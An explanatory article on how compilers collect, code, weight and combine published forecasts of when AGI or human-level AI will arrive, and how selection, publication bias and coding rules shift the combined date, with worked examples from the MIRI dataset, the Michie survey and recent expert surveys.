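# How Published AI Forecasts Are Collected and Filtered, and How the Rules Bias the Result

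## What a collection of AI forecasts contains and how it is made

A collection of AI forecasts contains published predictions of when artificial intelligence will reach some capability. The compiler usually reduces them to a single date or probability distribution, called the combined forecast. Research institutes, consultancies and websites publish such collections, and journalists and policymakers quote the results as what experts expect. Every compiler must decide which forecasts to include and how to turn each one into a number, and these decisions can shift the combined forecast by decades.

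Two 2026 summaries of expert opinion on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ by roughly twenty years. AGI is, broadly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Dilmegani says that *AGI/Singularity*, an article on the technology-research site AIMultiple, analyzes 10,000 predictions, and puts AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record at forecasting current events, gave 2047.

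Dilmegani included published surveys, statements by 18 individuals (several of whom run AI companies) and estimates from three forecasting platforms. The institute used only its own panel's answers. Dates also differ by source within Dilmegani's article, which reports that most surveys give a 50% chance somewhere between 2047 and 2061 and attributes the early dates to recent forecasts, "especially from entrepreneurs". The choice of sources does not explain the whole gap, because the definitions also differ. Dilmegani defines AGI as matching human abilities on all tasks. The institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

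### Four kinds of forecast

To collect survey answers, a researcher draws up a list of people to invite, called the sampling frame, and asks everyone on it the same questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the surveyors for the next round of that series wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, analysed answers from 1,580 respondents and published the results in September 2026.

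Public statements are forecasts that people volunteer in books, articles, talks or interviews. The speaker chooses when to make the forecast, how to word it and which milestone to predict. For example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in an October 2026 newspaper interview that he expected AGI within two to three years. *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017), by AI Impacts, a research project on the timing of advanced AI, separates these statements from surveys and identifies one large collection of them, the MIRI dataset.

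Explicit models produce a date from stated assumptions. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and when someone could afford it. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists the model's median date as 2052 in its review.

Crowd and market estimates pool the views of whoever chooses to take part. Metaculus is a website where volunteers enter probabilities. In February 2026, its main AGI question had nearly 2,000 responses and a median of 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, put a 45% chance on OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030. Because that is a single probability about one company, a compiler cannot get a year for the whole field from it.

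Some classifications differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adds scenario analysis as a category. The categories can also overlap in practice. Dilmegani's list of predictions by individuals includes an estimate that Cotra derived from trends in training computation.

The amount of material depends on whether one counts predictions or surveys. AI Impacts counted around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, date that figure to 2018, but it was already on a page that AI Impacts updated in June 2015, so it excludes predictions made since large language models took off. Surveys are easier to count. An early version of AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* listed twelve, Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 in 2022, and AI Impacts listed 20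 by January 2024. They ranged in size from about ten informal conversations to 1,714 answers. The December 2024 survey and the institute's 2026 panel came later.

Dilmegani's 10,000 is the sum of over 6,000 survey participants, 3,900 predictions on forecasting platforms and the 18 individuals. The article's data file holds 274 data points.

### Milestones and median years

AGI has no agreed definition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses his company's definition, which is a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind forecasts a "minimal AGI" that can do the cognitive tasks an average person can.

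Surveyors more often ask about HLMI, which has two meanings. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Human-level machine intelligence, as defined in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, arrives when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues gave the second definition to new respondents and the first to people who had answered an earlier survey. From here on, HLMI means the high-level version unless stated otherwise. Transformative AI (TAI), which Cotra's model forecasts, is defined by its effect on society, which must be as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

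Small changes of wording can matter more than any of this. In the December 2024 survey, the combined forecast was 2042 for HLMI, which concerns all tasks, and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. An occupation is arguably a bundle of tasks, and Portfolio reports that the surveyors themselves find the 56-year gap unclear. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the task figures from this series far more widely than the occupation figures, so readers mostly see the earlier date.

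Most of these dates are median years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100. These probabilities are cumulative. Each covers all the years up to its date, so a later date can't have a lower probability. The median year is 2045, because the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. The median isn't necessarily the most likely year of arrival, and this forecaster also gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

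The institute's median of 2050 is too early to list beside unconditional medians, because it assumes that AGI will arrive this century. The panel first gave the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists (the median answer was 80%), and then said when, assuming they do. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That year falls between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional probability reaches 75%. This arithmetic is rough, because the institute took medians across panellists separately for each question.

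### From search to combined forecast

Compilers make a collection of AI forecasts in seven steps, though they rarely describe them as a sequence. They search for forecasts, apply an inclusion rule, check for required variables, code the forecasts, remove repeats, weight the remaining forecasts, and combine them. An invented example can illustrate all seven. Vera Lund, a professor of robotics, tells a podcast host in 2024 that she would be surprised if human-level AI had not arrived by the end of the 2030s. A year later she repeats this to a newspaper.

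The compiler searches news archives and journal databases for "AGI". The podcast has no transcript, and Lund never used the term. The search finds her second statement because the newspaper's headline writer used it. If she had spoken only on the podcast, her forecast would be missing even though nobody had decided to exclude it.

The compiler next applies an inclusion rule, a condition that a forecast must meet to enter the collection. A compiler who accepts only peer-reviewed work would exclude Lund at this step. One who accepts only AI researchers has to decide whether roboticists count. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which AI Impacts tabulates, suggests that this choice hardly matters, since the median year was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for robotics experts. The median for non-experts was 2039, so admitting them would have made a large difference.

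If Lund's forecast is admitted, the compiler then checks it for the required variables, typically a year, a probability and a definition of the milestone. Lund gave only an approximate year, so a strict compiler would drop her forecast.

Such requirements also exclude people whose views are clear. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, covers an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 researchers answered that AGI already exists, so they have no future year to give. When they are counted, 66% of respondents place AGI within five years or in the past. If a compiler requires a future date, they drop out, and 56% of the remaining respondents place AGI within five years. Survey researchers also drop some responses. Zhang and colleagues received 524 responses and used 296 for their forecasts, after removing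 214 people who had skipped the forecasting questions, 12 whose cumulative probabilities did not rise as they should and two who had typed unintelligible text.

A more lenient compiler keeps Lund's forecast and codes it, converting her words into standard values such as a median year. Two coders can reasonably read her sentence differently. One records 2039 as her median. Another takes "surprised" to imply perhaps a 15% chance of being wrong, which makes 2039 her 85% year and puts her median earlier, for example at 2033. If a colleague of hers says "not before 2080", that forecast is censored, meaning it gives only a bound. The coder must then discard it or guess how far beyond 2080 the median lies.

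The compiler must also decide how to count repeated forecasts from the same person. Lund's two statements express one opinion, so a compiler who finds the podcast after all and counts both gives extra influence to people who often talk to the press. A compiler who keeps one entry per person must choose which one. Hassabis, for example, put AGI at about 50% by 2030 in early 2026 and at 2028 or 2029 by October.

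The last steps are to weight the entries and combine them. Suppose the collection has four other entries, with median years of 2029, 2031, 2047 and 2073, and every entry has equal weight.

| What the compiler does with Lund | Median of the entries | Mean of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her out | 2039 | 2045 |
| Enters her at 2039 | 2039 | 2044 |
| Enters her at 2033 | 2033 | 2043 |
| Enters her twice at 2033 | 2033 | 2041 |

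The coder's reading of one word changes the median by six years and the mean by one. If the 2047 entry were a survey of 300 people and the compiler weighted by headcount, the mean would be about 2047 however the coder treated Lund. Dilmegani mostly avoids this problem by taking weighted averages within each category and year, so that surveys do not outweigh individuals on the chart.

Compilers with full distributions can average probabilities instead of dates. If $F_i(t)$ is forecaster $i$'s cumulative probability for year $t$, the combined curve for $n$ forecasters is

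$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and the combined median is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%. The result can differ a lot from an average of medians. Take one forecaster with a median of 2032 who gives 80% by 2040, and another with a median of 2070 who gives 20% by 2040. Averaging their medians yields 2051. Averaging their probabilities yields 2040.

Grace and colleagues average probabilities in this way. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a shape and a scale parameter, to each person's three answers, then took the median of each parameter across people. The choice of method made little difference to the headline date. For the 2016 survey in the series, the published date was 2061, and Zhang and colleagues recalculated it as 2058. The method matters more for late dates, because a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually and so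 cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come.

### Two meanings of "biased"

Critics call a combined forecast biased if it misrepresents what some group of people believe or if it is wrong about what will happen. Misrepresentation caused by how the compiler selected the forecasts is selection bias. It can only be judged relative to a particular group, since a collection of company leaders' statements may represent company leaders well and AI researchers badly.

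Reducing one of these two faults can make the other worse. 80,000 Hours describes the leaders of AI companies as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI" and as having funds to raise, but also as among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. Published researchers as a whole seem less affected by selection, but they have clearly underestimated progress at least once. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and 80,000 Hours judges that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Adding company leaders to a survey of researchers therefore makes the result less representative of the field but may make it more accurate. The evidence for that possible gain in accuracy is an informal reading of recent years, without a scored record of the leaders' forecasts.

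AI Impacts sees the same tension in people who work directly on AGI. Optimists are more likely to join such a project, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But people who work on AGI probably also have the most relevant expertise, so excluding their forecasts removes some of that expertise along with a source of optimism.

Compilers can already test whether a survey's respondents are representative by comparing them with the people who did not answer. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that respondents had somewhat lower citation scores and were more likely to work in universities, though they saw no worrying level of response bias. That check covers only people on the invitation list. The surveyors behind the December 2024 round think their list itself under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on.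 Compilers can't check the accuracy of HLMI forecasts until HLMI arrives, so for now the only evidence comes from nearer milestones like the Python one.

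## Which forecasts are recorded in the first place

A compiler can only find forecasts that someone has made public, and many people with a view on when AI will arrive never publish it. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon their authors expected human-level AI. He suggests that most early researchers may have doubted that progress would be rapid, but had less motivation to write about it than the optimists did. If so, the published record favoured early dates before any compiler applied an inclusion rule.

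### Why early dates reach print more often

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons to expect published forecasts to favor earlier dates. One is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. "Homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. Writers of books and articles also want to surprise their readers, so they publish unusual dates more often than ordinary ones.

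This first reason favours very late dates as well as very early ones. It shifts the median only if the surprising dates fall mostly on one side, which depends on what the audience already thinks. A forecast of ten years surprises readers who assume that AI is a century away, while a forecast of 2080 would surprise readers who had come to expect AI within five years.

Concern about the consequences of AI skews published forecasts toward earlier dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in a decade has more reason to write about its social effects than someone who expects it in a century, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book. Optimists are also more likely to join the field, as already noted for AGI projects. This skews forecasts in the same direction, but it affects surveys of researchers as much as it affects their public statements.

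The remaining two reasons concern reverse predictions, which are forecasts that AI will not have arrived by some date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires passing for human in conversation, by 2029. The MIRI dataset of public statements recorded Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass by then.

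The same dataset contained several forecasts of exactly 70 years. They came from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers recorded each answer of "within 70 years" as a forecast of 70 years and ignored the other answers. If the question had been about 30 years, the dataset would have contained forecasts of 30 years from the same people. This error's direction is less clear than in Kapor's case, because the compilers dropped the people with the latest dates but gave the rest the latest date their answer allowed.

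Compilers can avoid both mistakes by recording the answers on each side, but they can't do much when people who expect late dates say nothing. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five leave it out because the world they describe doesn't have it. A compiler who reads all ten books finds only the five early forecasts. If those five writers name their decades, the median recorded forecast falls in the 2020s, while the median across all ten is 2050.

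The size of the shift depends on the year under discussion. Let $G(t)$ be the share of people who expect AI by year $t$, and suppose that a discussion of year $T$ draws forecasts only from those who expect AI by then. The recorded median $m$ is then the year for which

$$G(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,G(T).$$

In the example, $G(2050)$ is one half, so the recorded median is the date by which only a quarter of the authors expect AI. If the books were about 2100, all ten authors would mention AI and the bias would disappear. The bias is therefore largest in discussions of the near future.

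### Comparing statements with surveys

Most of these effects should be weaker in surveys. People usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and once they have started, they answer by default. Taking part takes little effort and is usually anonymous, so it attracts fewer people who want to promote a particular view. A survey researcher also records "no" as readily as "yes". AI Impacts therefore treats the gap between survey answers and public statements by similar people as an estimate of publication bias.

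AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* sorts the people in the dataset into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and others. It then compares each group's median predicted date with 2005–2012 surveys of roughly similar people.

| Survey | Similar people in the dataset | Median of statements | Median of survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel interviews, AI researchers | AI | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
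| Kruel interviews, AGI researchers | AGI | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference | AGI | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI conference | AGI and other | 2033–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| Klein | Futurist and other | 2030–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| AI@50 conference | AI and other | 2051–2062 | 2056 | within range |
| Bainbridge | Other | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

The four measurable differences average just under ten years. AI Impacts describes the effect as "on the order of a decade", but as less than a decade in its discussion of publication bias. Its separate note on the comparison gives both "roughly a decade" and zero to two decades. Some variation is unsurprising, since all these figures come from the same rough comparison.

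The three surveys marked "within range" add little evidence. For two of them, the statements span about 30 years, so almost any plausible survey result would have fallen within range. Their medians are also uncertain. AI Impacts lists Klein's median as anywhere from 2030 to 2050, and the median answer at AI@50 was "more than 50 years", which makes 2056 a lower bound.

AI Impacts calls the comparison non-rigorous and did not try to control for most variables. It classified people after only a cursory look at who they were. The groups are also small, since the statements made after 2000 come from 16 AI researchers, 13 AGI researchers, six futurists and six others. Some of the surveys were small too. The AGI-09 survey had 21 respondents and Bainbridge's had 26.

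The largest difference, 23 years for Bainbridge, is the least reliable. Bainbridge surveyed contributors to reports on emerging technologies, few of whom worked in AI, so AI Impacts compared them with the "other" group. It used 2062 as that group's median, but elsewhere in the same analysis it gives the median for "other" statements since 2000 as 2101. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, which may have arisen because it kept editing the dataset. Using 2101 makes the Bainbridge survey 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later, and reduces the average of the four differences from about ten years to zero.

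Two other flaws probably make the gap look too small. First, Alexander Kruel asked everyone he interviewed much the same questions, so his interviews resemble a survey, yet AI Impacts counted them on both sides of the comparison. Muehlhauser attributes 23 of the dataset's 65 forecasts to Kruel, so more than half of the statements since 2000 could be survey-like answers. Second, a public statement often gives the year under discussion instead of the speaker's median, which makes the statements look later than the speakers' real views. For example, someone who expects AI in 2035 and agrees that it will exist in 2060 enters the dataset at 2060.

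The claim that public statements are biased toward early dates therefore rests more on the arguments about who speaks up than on this measurement, which is old and compatible with anything from no effect to about two decades. Dilmegani's article reports a more recent gap between entrepreneurs' forecasts and survey results, but it can't replace this measurement, because entrepreneurs and surveyed researchers differ in much more than whether someone asked for their forecast.

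### The Michie survey of 1972

A much earlier survey can be used to check the common belief that the first AI researchers all expected human-level AI soon. Donald Michie directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh University. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a history drawn from archives, reports that he gave a questionnaire to the participants at a conference on Lake Como in June 1972. He later distributed it to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level".

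Stuart Armstrong lists the answers in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a forum post on behalf of his co-author Kaj Sotala. They add up to 63, so four people apparently skipped the question.

| Answer | Year implied | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 |
| 20 years | 1992 | 16 |
| 50 years | 2022 | 20 |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 26 |

Only 17 of the 63 (27%) expected human-level AI within 20 years, and the median answer was 50 years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is further off than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. She adds that the options were coarse. Someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50, so the true median may have been closer to those of later surveys. Even so, these respondents were not noticeably more optimistic than those surveyed four decades later.

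Muehlhauser notes that Michie doesn't seem to have asked his survey respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts reports in *Michie Survey* that Michie's paper contains little about his method, so it is unclear how he chose the 67 respondents or whether they were typical of the field.

Public statements from the same period predicted AI much sooner. AI Impacts' edited version of the MIRI dataset has six predictions from before 1980, and all six put AI less than 30 years away, which is the median distance across the whole dataset. If early forecasters had been as likely as later ones to exceed that median, the chance of all six falling below it would be $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%. In Michie's survey, 41% of respondents expected a wait of more than 50 years.

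Publication bias or a change of mind among researchers could explain that contrast. At least five of the six statements date from before 1971. Muehlhauser concludes from histories of the field that most AI researchers recognised how hard the problem was in the first half of the 1970s or before. Michie may have surveyed them just after they lost their early optimism. There is no survey from 1960 to settle the question.

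Armstrong makes a weaker comparison in his post, between the forecasts in Michie's survey and all the others in the MIRI dataset. He tentatively concludes, from what he calls a single data point, that experts who volunteer forecasts are more optimistic than experts in general. AI Impacts objects that most of the other forecasts date from recent decades, so the two sets differ in date as well as in whether experts volunteered them.

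Counting a survey as one prediction can also change a collection's result. The original MIRI dataset counted Michie's survey this way, and Grace found that it apparently included the survey a second time by accident, under the names of two researchers who had cited it. Leaving out the duplicate, she counted 11 other predictions from before 1980, so Michie's survey is one of 12 entries and has about 8% of the weight. If each respondent is counted separately, the survey makes up 63 of 74 forecasts, or 85%, and the median for the period becomes 50 years.

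Neither weighting is obviously correct. A large survey counted by headcount can outweigh everything else in a collection, but counting Michie's survey as a single entry reduces 63 mostly cautious researchers to one entry among a dozen, most of them from well-known optimists. AI Impacts removed surveys from its edited version on the grounds that a survey median and an individual's statement are different kinds of evidence. That is a reasonable rule, but anyone who looks only at the remaining statements won't see that most of the surveyed researchers were cautious. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question before 2005, so for the first half-century of AI research, Michie's is the only known survey that can correct the impression left by public statements.

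### Famous forecasts and easily found ones

Histories of AI repeat a few early forecasts, and people often quote them without the context that would soften them. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. It is therefore unclear whether he was forecasting anything like HLMI.

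Another much-quoted forecast may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". A compiler who takes the quotation from a secondary source adds an extremely early date that Minsky denied giving.

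Cautious remarks from the same years are less familiar. In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider passed on an estimate that it would take about 20 years before machines could do much militarily significant thinking alone. He allowed five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers, which left 15 years to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Both remarks would be hard to code as a year in a collection of forecasts.

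Selection by fame can also affect serious analysis. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases and concludes, among other lessons, that experts are generally overconfident. But experts who make a bold forecast and turn out to be badly wrong are more likely to become famous for it than experts who cautiously decline to give a date. Five famous cases can therefore illustrate how overconfidence happens, but they can't show how common it is. Not all five were failures. Armstrong et al. judged the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s AI very prescient and Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good.

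Obscure forecasts are also more likely to enter a collection if the searchers have contacts among the people who made them. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dataset and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from Kruel's interviews. The original searchers were contractors working with MIRI, which had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's co-founders was also among the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with contacts among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts. He came across several forecasts that qualified for the dataset but were missing from it.

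Coverage over time is just as uneven. The searchers found only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computing power. They are very weak evidence of what the field as a whole expected in that period.

### Expired forecasts

Some collections select forecasts by their outcome. Until a milestone is reached, every forecast that it would happen by a date now past is wrong. A list of only these expired forecasts therefore has a 100% failure rate, regardless of how skilled the forecasters were or how accurate the unexpired forecasts turn out to be.

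Michie's survey shows how little that rate reveals. By January 2015, when Grace wrote about the survey, the 17 people who had answered 10 or 20 years had been proved wrong. After 2022, so had the 20 who had answered 50 years. A list of expired answers would have shown every answer wrong both times, 17 out of 17 and then 37 out of 37. To reflect what the group believed, the rate has to count all 63 respondents, of whom 27% had been proved wrong by 2015 and 59% have been by now.

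The website Boys Who Cried AI archives predictions about AGI and related milestones. Its *Methodology & scope* requires a forecast to come from a researcher, executive or public intellectual with an identifiable role in AI, name a specific year or short window, and have a traceable source. The forecast's date must also have passed, unless the forecast is prominent enough to log as still open. This last rule describes a forecast whose date has passed as one that the forecaster has retracted or that events have falsified, and has no equivalent description for a forecast that came true.

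This makes no difference for AGI yet, but the archive also accepts dated predictions of severe effects on jobs or society, and some of those could come true on time. The open entries reduce the selection by outcome, but choosing them by prominence reintroduces selection by fame. Because every entry needs a specific year, the archive excludes people who doubted AGI without naming one.

By contrast, every past forecast that AGI would not arrive by a date that has now passed was correct, so a list of those would have a 100% success rate. That wouldn't show that sceptics are good forecasters, either, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. A forecast of 2080 can't be proved wrong before 2080 unless AGI arrives first, and if it does, every forecast of a later date fails on the same day.

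Forecasts whose dates pass without the predicted event still count against the people who made them, especially when the same person keeps missing. The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Forecasts that include a probability are harder to judge. If 2030 passes without AGI, that alone won't show that Hassabis's estimate of about 50% by that year was wrong. A compiler would need many such forecasts from him to tell whether his probabilities were any good.

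A fairer test uses a complete set of forecasts, fixed before anyone knows the outcomes, and covers milestones that can arrive early as well as late. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* applies this test to narrower milestones whose arrival dates researchers had forecast. AI had progressed faster than they forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. An archive of expired forecasts would have included only the slower fields.

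## Turning loose statements into dates: the MIRI dataset and its revision

Once a compiler has collected public statements, someone has to turn each one into a year. The MIRI dataset is the best-documented case. Its compilers published their data and coding rules, so others could recode the statements, remove doubtful entries and find a serious mistake in the original analysis.

### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

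Armstrong says that MIRI, then named the Singularity Institute, and Muehlhauser commissioned the dataset. Muehlhauser later criticised how few groups the forecasts came from. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature, Sotala sorted what they found into categories, and Armstrong assigned the dates.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reports that the searchers collected 257 predictions made since 1950, most of which gave no date. The collection included conditional scenarios (if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment), plans such as simulating a scanned human brain, and general claims about the field. *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012) says that even the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies was counted as a prediction. Only 95 of the 257, or 37%, could be read as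 a timeline for human-level AI, and very few of those gave a year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving.

Turning statements into dates excluded some sceptics, because in the early decades people who doubted AI tended to call it impossible rather than give a date. Armstrong found no dated prediction from before the 1990s that looked more than fifty years ahead. Later doubters more often said that AI would take a century or two, which could be recorded as a date. Part of the apparent rise in very long forecasts among the 95 dates therefore comes from a change in how sceptics worded their doubts.

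### Armstrong's single date

Armstrong gave each of the 95 statements one date, which he called its median estimate for human-level AI. He followed four rules:

- If the speaker gave a year with a 50% chance, use that year.
- If the speaker gave a range, use its midpoint, rounded down.
- If the source reported the opinions of several experts, use the median expert's date.
- If the speaker predicted only partial AI or superintelligent AI, use that date without adjusting it.

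Phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" don't fit any of these rules neatly, because they can describe either a range or a deadline. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and decided case by case. He assigned only a date the speaker had given or the midpoint of a range. He called some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary" and expected that the process had introduced some biases.

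The rule about partial and superintelligent AI relies on errors cancelling out. Someone who predicts partial AI for 2030 presumably expects human-level AI later, and someone who predicts superintelligence for 2030 presumably expects human-level AI earlier. Armstrong did not adjust either kind of date because the dataset had few of either kind, in roughly equal numbers. Even if the errors cancel in the average, the individual dates are still wrong.

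A bigger problem with the midpoint rule is that the midpoint of a range is the speaker's median only if the speaker thinks AI is certain to arrive within the range and equally likely to arrive in either half of it. Muehlhauser quotes a 1977 remark by John McCarthy, one of the field's pioneers, that it would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint of that range gives 2229, which is a defensible reading. But McCarthy probably meant that he didn't know even the order of magnitude. The natural middle is then the geometric mean, $\sqrt{5 \times 500} = 50$ years, which gives 2027, about two centuries earlier.

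When Armstrong put the data online, he released one version with his dates and one without. He asked readers to choose their criteria in advance, code the second version themselves, and publish the result whether or not it matched his.

### AI Impacts' two dates

AI Impacts later recoded the statements using a different method. For each statement it recorded up to two years. The latest unlikely year (its own term is "maximum improbable year") is the latest year by which the speaker implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. The earliest likely year ("minimum probable year") is the earliest year by which the speaker implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. If $u$ is the latest unlikely year, $\ell$ the earliest likely year and $m$ the speaker's actual median year, then

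$$u \le m \le \ell.$$

Many statements give only one of the two bounds. In a statement like "AI will arrive in about 2045", both bounds are 2045. Applying both methods to five other statements shows where the methods differ.

| Statement | Armstrong's single date | Latest unlikely year | Earliest likely year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In about 100 years" (said in 2010) | 2110 | 2110 | 2110 |
| "Within about 100 years" (said in 2010) | 2060 or 2110 | none | 2110 |
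| An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" within the twentieth century (Good, 1965) | 1982 or 2000 | none | 2000 |
| "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" | 2050 or no entry | 2050 | none |
| "Five to 500 years" (McCarthy, 1977) | 2229 | 1982 | 2477 |

The first two statements differ only in that one says "in" and the other "within". If the coder treats "within about 100 years" as a range, its midpoint is 2060, fifty years earlier than the date for "in about 100 years". AI Impacts doubts that people who choose one phrase or the other mean dates so far apart. Its own method gives both statements the same earliest likely year, and records no latest unlikely year for the "within" statement because the speaker has not ruled out an early arrival.

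Unusually, Good said outright that the machine was more probable than not, which is what AI Impacts' definition requires. But 2000 is a poor guide to his median, since he had guessed 1978 only three years earlier.

The main advantage of recording two years is that AI Impacts can keep censored forecasts, such as the denial about 2050. It can keep that denial as a lower bound, whereas none of Armstrong's rules covers it.

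Some of that advantage disappears when AI Impacts summarises the data, because it takes the median of each column separately. Speakers who say only that AI will not arrive by some date are missing from the column of earliest likely years, and those who give only a deadline are missing from the other column. The two medians therefore come from partly different groups of people. For any one speaker the true median lies between the two bounds, but the group's median need not lie between the medians of the two columns.

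### What the revision removed

AI Impacts also changed which statements were in the dataset. It removed several kinds of entry:

- summaries of large surveys that the original dataset had counted as single predictions
- duplicates of the same data from different sources
- predictions by the same person less than ten years apart
- entries that someone appeared to have collected in a biased way, where AI Impacts could not correct the bias
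- entries that did not seem to be about general AI.

AI Impacts may have removed a few more for similar reasons. It also added predictions it knew were missing and corrected small typographical errors. These changes reduced the dataset from 95 entries to 65. Since AI Impacts added some entries, it must have removed more than 30, or about a third of the original collection. It lists the deleted entries in a separate sheet and keeps editing the dataset as it finds gaps and mistakes.

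The ten-year rule is a compromise between counting every statement and keeping one per person, but the result can depend on where the compiler starts. Good made forecasts in 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970. A compiler who starts with the 1959 forecast drops the next two and can keep the one from 1970, while starting with 1962 means dropping the other three, because each is within ten years of it. Ten years is also a long time for a subject that changes quickly. If applied to statements from 2026, the rule would allow only one of the two dates that Hassabis gave within a single year.

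### Why the mean moved and the median did not

The revision and the recoding had different effects on the summary dates that AI Impacts reports.

| Entries and coding | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Original 95 entries, single date | 2040 | 2030 |
| Revised 65 entries, single date | 2046 | 2030 |
| Revised entries, latest unlikely year | 2067 | 2033 |
| Revised entries, earliest likely year | 2067 | 2037 |

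With the coding held fixed, the revision moved the mean six years later and left the median unchanged. The mean rose because the 30 entries by which the collection shrank had an average date of about 2027. The original dates add up to 95 × 2040 and the revised ones to 65 × 2046, a difference of 60,810, or 2027 per entry. This is approximate, since AI Impacts rounded the means and also added some entries, but it suggests that the entries lost were mostly ordinary forecasts close to the median.

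Removing dates from around the middle of a list barely changes the median, but it raises the mean if the very late dates remain, because they are averaged with fewer ordinary ones. The 95 original predictions exceeded 2030 by a total of 950 years, an average of 10, while the 65 revised predictions exceeded it by 1,040 years, an average of 16.

One of the late dates was Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert's prediction, and by 2012 he no longer stood by it. That one entry raised the mean of the original dataset by almost two years. If he had written 3007 instead, the mean would have risen by another eight years and the median wouldn't have changed. AI Impacts calls its own means "fairly meaningless" for this reason.

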